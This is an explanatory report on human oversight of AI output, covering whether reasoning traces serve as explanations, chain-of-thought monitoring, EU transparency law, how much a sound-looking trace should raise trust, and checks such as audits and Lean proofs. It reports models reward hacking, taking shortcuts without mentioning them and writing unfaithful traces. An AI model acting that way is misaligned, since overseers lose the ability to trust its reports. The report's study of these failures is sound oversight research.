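The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI also becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. It is hard to reward careful review when approving everything looks almost as good.

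Payment can give supervisors a reason to avoid an AI's explanations. In Chan's main experiment, people acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, people were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, so making explanations available on request would not have protected the borrowers the AI penalised.

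Leaving full responsibility with the supervisor has problems too. Eleven of the German trainees said responsibility stays with the doctor, but seven worried that AI could make doctors feel less responsible. In the survey by Stolze and Strässle, eight of 50 software professionals said responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse. One tutor in the grading workshops felt safer because they could share responsibility for the result. A person who feels the AI has taken on part of the decision may check it less carefully, whatever the law requires of overseers.

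Keeping the trace on file could make it easier to blame the supervisor. After a mistake, an employer could argue that the supervisor had access to the reasoning and should have found the fault. That would be fair if the trace contained a visible error and the supervisor had the time, knowledge and authority to correct it, but not if the supervisor was a tutor with 15 seconds per answer, or a loan officer given a trace that left out the factor that decided the case.

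Employers can check whether supervisors are protecting anyone by recording what the supervisors would have decided without the model, which outputs they changed and whether the changes were right. If supervisors change few outputs, the model may be reliable, or the supervisors may be missing its mistakes or afraid to object. Reviewing a random sample of approved cases would help show whether mistakes are getting through, and asking supervisors in confidence about decisions they disagreed with could reveal whether they are afraid to object.

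## Does a reasoning trace count as an explanation?

A loan officer who gives a rejected applicant the reasons in a model's trace is using the trace to explain the decision. Whether the trace can serve as an explanation depends on what people need explanations for, a question researchers were debating before reasoning models existed.

### Earlier findings on explanations

The field of explainable AI tries to make AI output understandable to people. Its older methods mostly showed what had influenced a prediction, for example by highlighting the words that led a classifier to judge a review positive. Many researchers hoped that such explanations would help people decide when to trust a system.

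Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had often raised people's accuracy, but in studies where the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, help raised people's accuracy to 75%, but the AI alone reached 87%. Any text that persuaded people to defer to the AI could have produced a similar gain.

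The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 participants. The AI got 84% right on beer and book reviews and 65% on LSAT problems. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted text. For the LSAT problems, it was an argument of one or two sentences, and the researchers prepared these arguments for both right and wrong options.

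On the beer reviews, people got 82% right unaided, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone on any task. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes when they saw the explanation. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to ignore the AI.

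Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that such results occur because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person given only that answer must either trust it or solve the maze, but if the AI also highlights a path, the person can check it in seconds. Highlighted words in a review don't let a person check the answer, because they show what influenced the AI but not that it was right.

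Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three the gain came from the AI's answer and confidence, without any explanation. This pattern fits their theory but doesn't independently test it, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

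Their maze also shows where a reasoning trace might help. A valid derivation can establish a mathematical answer, just as a clear path establishes that the maze has an exit. But a false step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, just as a blocked path doesn't prove that there is no exit. A raw trace also includes the dead ends, so it takes longer to check than a highlighted path. When a model predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, no trace can let the loan officer verify the prediction in advance.

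### A faithful account of the model

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the traces of current models are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

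They require that a trace's steps be sound, that the answer depend on those steps, and that the trace include everything relevant that caused the answer. To test dependence, they propose replacing a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. In one example of failure, a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Someone who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer.

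A supervisor doesn't always need a trace to meet all of these conditions. A trace that accurately records a misreading fails the test of soundness but can still be useful. The test of dependence has the same weakness as the sentence-deletion experiment. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", but it may have used that step in the original run.

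Their case against treating a trace as *sufficient* is much stronger, and the experiments with planted hints support it. They value traces for communication and don't recommend abandoning them, but they want researchers to check them by altering steps, training a second model to recognise steps that had no effect, or changing the model's internal activity. They accept that none of these methods yet closes the gap between what a model computes and what it writes.

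### A window for oversight

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety", published in July 2025, asks developers to track how well traces can be monitored. On this view, a trace is worth reading if it sometimes reveals misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, even if it omits much. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which traces revealed that AI agents were reward hacking.

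Emmons, Jenner and colleagues expect reasoning traces to be most useful for detecting misbehaviour on tasks that a model can't do without written steps. Li and colleagues describe Emmons and Jenner's group as treating the detection of misbehaviour as more important than faithfulness when monitoring a model in use.

This position is compatible with that of Barez and colleagues, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both their paper and the one from July 2025. A trace can be too incomplete to explain an answer and still contain a plan to cheat. The main risk, as in Google's accidental training run, is treating a trace that shows no sign of misbehaviour as evidence of good behaviour.

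### Part of the interface

A third position is that a trace should be judged by how useful it is to its readers. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to whether an explanation improves a decision. Barez and colleagues describe a similar view, using the example of a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can check it against the textbook and the patient.

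That defence applies only to the decision about the current patient and doesn't extend to predicting what the model will do with the next one. Fok and Weld also limit their argument to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how it will handle new cases.

The effect on readers that a designer chooses to measure also matters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls traces a "particularly contested approach to explainability" and warns that they may increase trust because they look plausible. A company that judged its traces by users' trust would therefore favor plausible traces, whether or not they improved users' decisions.

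Readers may also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about charts explaining a model's decisions on credit-card limits. The participants generally understood what the charts showed, but when they wanted information that a chart didn't contain, they often made a plausible assumption. For example, some took a curve showing how the score would change with one feature as evidence of that feature's importance.

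Giving people more charts, or a chatbot that supplied them on request, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that first told people what the chart could not show and why, and then offered a chart that could answer their question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Nobody in the study read a reasoning trace, but people could easily make a similar mistake with one by assuming that the reasons it gives are the only ones.

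### Separate evidence for each claim

In November 2026, Li and colleagues proposed that researchers stop using evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another. They describe a chain that runs from the model's internal computation to its trace, then to its answer, and finally to a monitor's verdict. Anyone making a claim about oversight would publish a short "licensing statement" that lists the property claimed, the kind of trace examined, and the links in the chain that the claim requires. They would mark each of these links as supported, unsupported or assumed. A single unsupported link rules out the conclusion, and an assumed link makes it conditional.

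Their study of computer security shows why a monitor's failure doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful. DeepSeek-14B checked 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability and suppressed it in 59 test cases. The model's verdict changed in 15 of them, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. They take this as evidence that the reasoning in the trace is connected to what determined the answer.

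The panel of language models had the correct answers but still missed most incorrect analyses. It chose the right label for this model's work (correct, partly correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels (a kappa of 0.56), but the panel's kappa with either set of human labels was only about 0.15. The poor results were therefore at least partly due to the panel itself.

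The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. The difference between the 15 changed verdicts and the numbers for random patterns was borderline significant (p = 0.051), and Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the traces were faithful. But their argument doesn't depend on faithfulness, because a panel that already has the correct answer can judge an analysis either way.

To show how a licensing statement would work, they imagine a university auditing a tutoring assistant that might defer to false claims of authority. The evidence comes from their experiment with a professor's hint:

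| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model to trace | 73% of traces mention the professor, but no test confirmed that the hint worked as they describe | Unsupported |
| Trace to answer | Not tested | Assumed |
| Trace and answer to monitor | The monitor classified 22 of 22 cases correctly | Supported |

The university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases. It could assume only provisionally that the answers were based on the stated reasoning, until someone tested whether they were. It could not present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

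The evidence is limited even for the supported link. A perfect score on 22 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. The monitor was also given the correct answers, which a university wouldn't have for every question a student asks. The score doesn't show that the trace helped, because the final answers alone were enough.

Li and colleagues accept that newer models will probably be better monitors, but argue that a better monitor would still not show that a trace is faithful. Once monitors outperform people, agreement with human labels will no longer be enough to validate them. Researchers would need another check, such as running a reported attack to see whether it works.

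### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, set different duties for different audiences:

| Rule | Who it is meant to inform | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Enough transparency and instruction to interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
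| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, stay alert to overreliance, and override or stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Already applies |

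The later dates for Articles 13 and 14 come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July without changing the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 86. The December 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the August 2028 date covers AI in regulated products. For those products, the European Commission may limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14 where other EU law protects people equally well.

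It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The amendment kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 (FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), and Article 86 appears to fall under it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. A customer refused a loan today may therefore have a right to an explanation under the Act but find that right hard to enforce.

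A trace could help a bank interpret a particular output, but it couldn't satisfy Article 13 by itself. The instructions must also cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, which no single trace reveals. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents that describe the limits of explanations as well as the capabilities of the system. For a reasoning model, such a card could state whether users see the raw trace or a summary, and how often the trace omitted a planted hint in tests.

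Article 14 concerns what overseers can do, so it fits the view of a trace as part of the interface. A trace that helped them find and override mistakes would count towards compliance even if it were unfaithful. One that made them accept more wrong answers would work against the duty to keep them alert to overreliance.

Article 86 requires the organisation that made the decision to give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes it, and to explain the main elements of the decision. The article applies even if a person made the final decision using the AI's output. If a loan officer added a fact or gave less weight to one of the model's reasons, the trace would not show it. The trace could supply at most part of the explanation.

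The GDPR sets the hardest test for a trace. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case of CK, an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that such a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judgment, as quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires the explanation to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible".

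The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. A trace that cites a bankruptcy when the applicant's postcode decided the outcome fails, however clear it is. The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, which probably rules out handing over a raw trace. A summary could be short enough, but it would be no more faithful than the trace behind it. A company also cannot refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. This could matter where developers keep raw traces hidden.

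The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank could find this out by running the model again with, say, a higher income or no bankruptcy, repeating each version often enough to allow for random variation. This would answer loan customers' questions about what they could change to get a different result, and the bank would not have to rely on the trace. It could also compare the results with the reasons in the trace before a loan officer repeated those reasons to anyone.

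## How much should a trace change a supervisor's trust?

A supervisor who reads a trace and finds nothing wrong has some evidence that the answer is right. How much depends on how often the model's wrong answers come with traces that look just as good. If every wrong answer came with such a trace, a sound-looking trace would be no reason to trust the answer more.

### The weight of a sound-looking trace

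The strength of this evidence is a ratio:

Weight = share of right answers whose traces look sound ÷ share of wrong answers whose traces look sound

Odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × weight

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before the supervisor reads the trace. Suppose also that 90% of its right answers have sound-looking traces. If 60% of its wrong answers do too, a sound-looking trace multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90/60), to 6 to 1, and trust should rise from 80% to only about 86%. If 20% of its wrong answers have sound-looking traces, such a trace multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 18 to 1, and trust should rise to about 95%.

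For 100 answers, the counts are:

| | 60% of wrong answers have sound-looking traces | 20% of wrong answers have sound-looking traces |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with sound-looking traces | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong answers with sound-looking traces | 12 | 4 |
| Chance of being right if the trace looks sound | 86% | 95% |
| Chance of being right if the trace looks flawed | 50% | 33% |

In both cases, a flawed-looking trace should lower trust much more than a sound-looking one raises it. The right level of trust also depends on how accurate the model is on that kind of question. On harder questions, where the model is right only half the time, the same sound-looking traces would justify trust of 60% and 82%.

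Two experiments give a rough idea of real weights, if we use a reader's acceptance of the answer as a stand-in for judging the trace sound. The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues accepted right diagnoses about three times as often as wrong ones, a weight of about 3, whether or not they saw GPT-4's steps. The high-school graduates who read raw traces for Palod and colleagues accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, a weight of 1.4. If the model is right 80% of the time, a radiologist's acceptance should raise someone else's trust to about 92%, and a graduate's to about 85%.

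An employer can estimate how much weight a trace deserves by having supervisors judge traces for past answers that the employer, but not the supervisors, knows to be right or wrong. A precise estimate requires many wrong answers. If supervisors judged the traces sound for 12 of 20 wrong answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and the justified trust in an answer with a sound-looking trace anywhere from 91% down to 82%.

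The same calculation works for claims about behaviour. In Google's accidental training run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If traces never mention shortcuts that the model didn't take, a trace that mentions no shortcut became weaker evidence of good behaviour, with its weight falling from about 9 to less than 3.

### When is a check worth its cost?

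Even 95% trust leaves one answer in 20 wrong. A supervisor should check an answer further if

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose an error costs 500, a check costs 20, and checks catch 70% of errors. If a sound-looking trace justifies 86% trust, a check saves 1/7 × 0.7 × 500 = 50 on average, which is more than 20, so the supervisor should check. If it justifies 95% trust, the average saving is 1/19 × 0.7 × 500, or about 18, so the supervisor should accept the answer. The average saving equals the cost of the check when trust is about 94%.

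In the first case, the supervisor should check the answer no matter how the trace looks, because a flawed-looking trace makes an error even more likely. Reading the trace can't change that decision, although it may help with the check. In the second case, skipping the check when the trace looks sound avoids 76 checks per 100 answers, which saves 1,520. But it also lets through four wrong answers, and checking those would have saved 1,400 on average. The net gain is 120, or 1.2 per answer. If reading a trace costs more than that, the supervisor would do better to check every answer without reading the traces.

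Traces are more useful when checks are expensive. If a check cost 100, a supervisor without traces would check nothing, because each check would save only 70 on average. With traces, the supervisor could check only the answers whose traces look flawed. The net gain per 100 answers, before subtracting the cost of reading the traces, would be 1,200 in the first case and 3,200 in the second.

The rule assumes that checks never damage right answers and that they catch errors equally well whatever the trace looks like. Errors behind convincing traces may be harder to catch. If checks caught only a quarter of them, the left side in the first case would fall to about 18 and the supervisor would not check under the rule, even though one answer in seven would still be wrong. The supervisor would then need to find a better check or consider not using the model for that task.

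### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

Researchers have also tried to help people judge AI advice better by changing how they receive it, for example with cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt quick acceptance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them in a study of 199 people. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to press a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence.

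When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing function and 64% of the time without one. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with a forcing function and 8% without one. But people who had no AI got 49% of the same cases right, so forcing functions undid only part of the harm.

People chose the correct ingredient about equally often with and without forcing functions (57% and 56%). The averages imply that people with a forcing function followed correct suggestions slightly less often (about 67% compared with 72%). By this rough estimate, the weight of their acceptance rose from 1.1 to 1.4. The three forcing functions did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

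Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing functions did not reduce how much AI recommendations influenced 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. This was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Fernandes and colleagues hid the model's answer behind a button for one group, and that group solved the fewest problems. This was a weak test of having people decide before they see the answer, because participants had already seen the model's full reasoning. The researchers recommend asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the trace or the answer, but their experiment didn't test that.

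### Disclaimers and confidence displays

Deciding first can still leave people unable to tell good advice from bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. The other three saw one of these changes:

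- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.
- **Highlighting:** red and pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it.

The results for the LSAT questions cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
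|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio has the same form as the weight of a trace. With ordinary advice, the ratio was barely above 1, even though everyone had decided before seeing the advice.

Bo and colleagues conclude that these changes can reduce overreliance but generally don't make reliance more appropriate. Highlighting, for example, made people switch to wrong advice 18 points less often. They also switched to right advice 14 points less often, though that drop was not statistically significant.

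The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and only on the LSAT questions. The researchers compared 12 such ratios across the two tasks, so one result this strong could easily be due to chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly taken or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on supervisors' own sense of certainty.

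The highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertainty about individual words rather than the answer. An accurate confidence figure for the whole answer should work better because it gives the chance that the answer is right. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure to an explanation.

### Feedback and help that depends on trust

The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study saw an accurate confidence figure and got feedback after each case, yet they accepted far more misdiagnoses when their trust was high. Every group had both, so the experiment doesn't show whether the doctors would have done worse without them.

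The researchers then tried intervening only when trust was high or low. When a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. In those cases, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10% to 23% and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8% to 20%, both for doctors and for lay people answering science questions. Lay people also did better when they had to pause for 10 seconds after seeing the advice. When trust was below 5, giving reasons in favour of the AI's answer led people to reject less of its correct advice.

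Reasons against an answer helped less when people saw them every time, so timing seems to matter. With an overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse if they always saw such reasons than if they never saw them. The dual explanations that Palod and colleagues tested may have the same problem, because they always argued both sides. However, the groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and participants had to report their trust after every problem. The researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone, so a product would have to keep asking its users.

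Feedback may also improve the checking itself. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after receiving feedback on their performance, though the study had no comparison group without feedback. In ordinary work, supervisors may never learn which of the answers they accepted were wrong.

### Planted errors and random audits

An employer can create that feedback by planting errors among the real answers and telling supervisors which ones they missed. The results also show how often supervisors miss wrong answers, which is the denominator of the weight. Huang and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both propose planting errors, but neither group tested whether it makes reviewers more careful.

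Tests with planted errors can overstate how well supervisors catch errors if the planted ones are easier to find than the model's own. Suppose supervisors catch 80% of planted errors but only 40% of the model's own. In the example above, the employer would think that a sound-looking trace justified 95% trust when it justified only 86%.

An employer can estimate how much trust is justified by having someone recheck a random sample of the answers that supervisors accepted, preferably without first reading the traces. A sample of 50 would contain about seven errors if 86% trust is justified, and two or three if 95% is. An auditor who catches 70% of errors would find about five in the first case and two in the second, so the employer would need a larger sample to tell the cases apart with confidence.

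Audits also measure how many wrong answers remain after the supervisors have done their work, which is the result that matters most to the employer.

### Checking the result without the trace

A supervisor can also ignore the trace and check the answer another way, such as by running the code, looking up the source or having a second person solve the problem. Suppose the model and the second person are each right 80% of the time, and the second person makes the same mistake as the model in 5% of the cases where the model is wrong. The weight of their agreement is then 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, which raises trust in the model's answer from 80% to 98%. But if the second person reads the trace first and repeats half of the model's mistakes, the weight falls to 1.6 and trust rises only to 86%.

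Whether people check an AI's answer also depends on how much work checking takes. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying an answer took less effort than solving the problem.

Mathematics now offers the clearest example of checking a result without its trace. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts. Readers had to judge the rest without any record of how the model had found them.

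About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the basic rules of logic, so it rejects a persuasive but invalid step. If 90% of correct proofs passed and only one wrong proof in a thousand did, passing would have a weight of 900 and would raise trust from 80% to 99.97%.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for machine checking, because three manuscripts picked at random would all have lacked code about 17% of the time, and these three shared a single error. The way Lean works is a stronger reason to trust the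 checked proofs.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". But a missing Lean proof is only weak evidence against a result, because many correct results have none.

Machine-checked proofs still need a human reader. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, explains that someone has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the theorem in the paper. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would expose that mistake, since no proof of a false statement should pass. A statement that is true but weaker than the theorem is harder to notice. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.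 One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result.

Reading a statement can be far less work than reading a proof. One of OpenAI's papers, on where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that its Lean statement is nine lines. Other statements are much longer. For the classification of finite simple groups, which another company's system has proved in Lean, a person would have to check about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, by Xena's count.

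Such proofs are also getting faster to produce. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. When checks take less work, they are worthwhile at higher levels of trust. In the example with 95% trust, a check was expected to save about 18, so a supervisor who skipped it at a cost of 20 should carry it out if the cost falls to 5.

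Few supervisors have a check as decisive as Lean. A bank can't verify a forecast that a customer will repay a loan until the customer repays or defaults. It can keep the traces, wait for the outcomes, and count how often good and bad forecasts came with sound-looking reasoning. It could then use those counts to decide how much weight to give the traces of later forecasts. The counts would exclude applicants the bank refused, because it can't observe whether they would have repaid.
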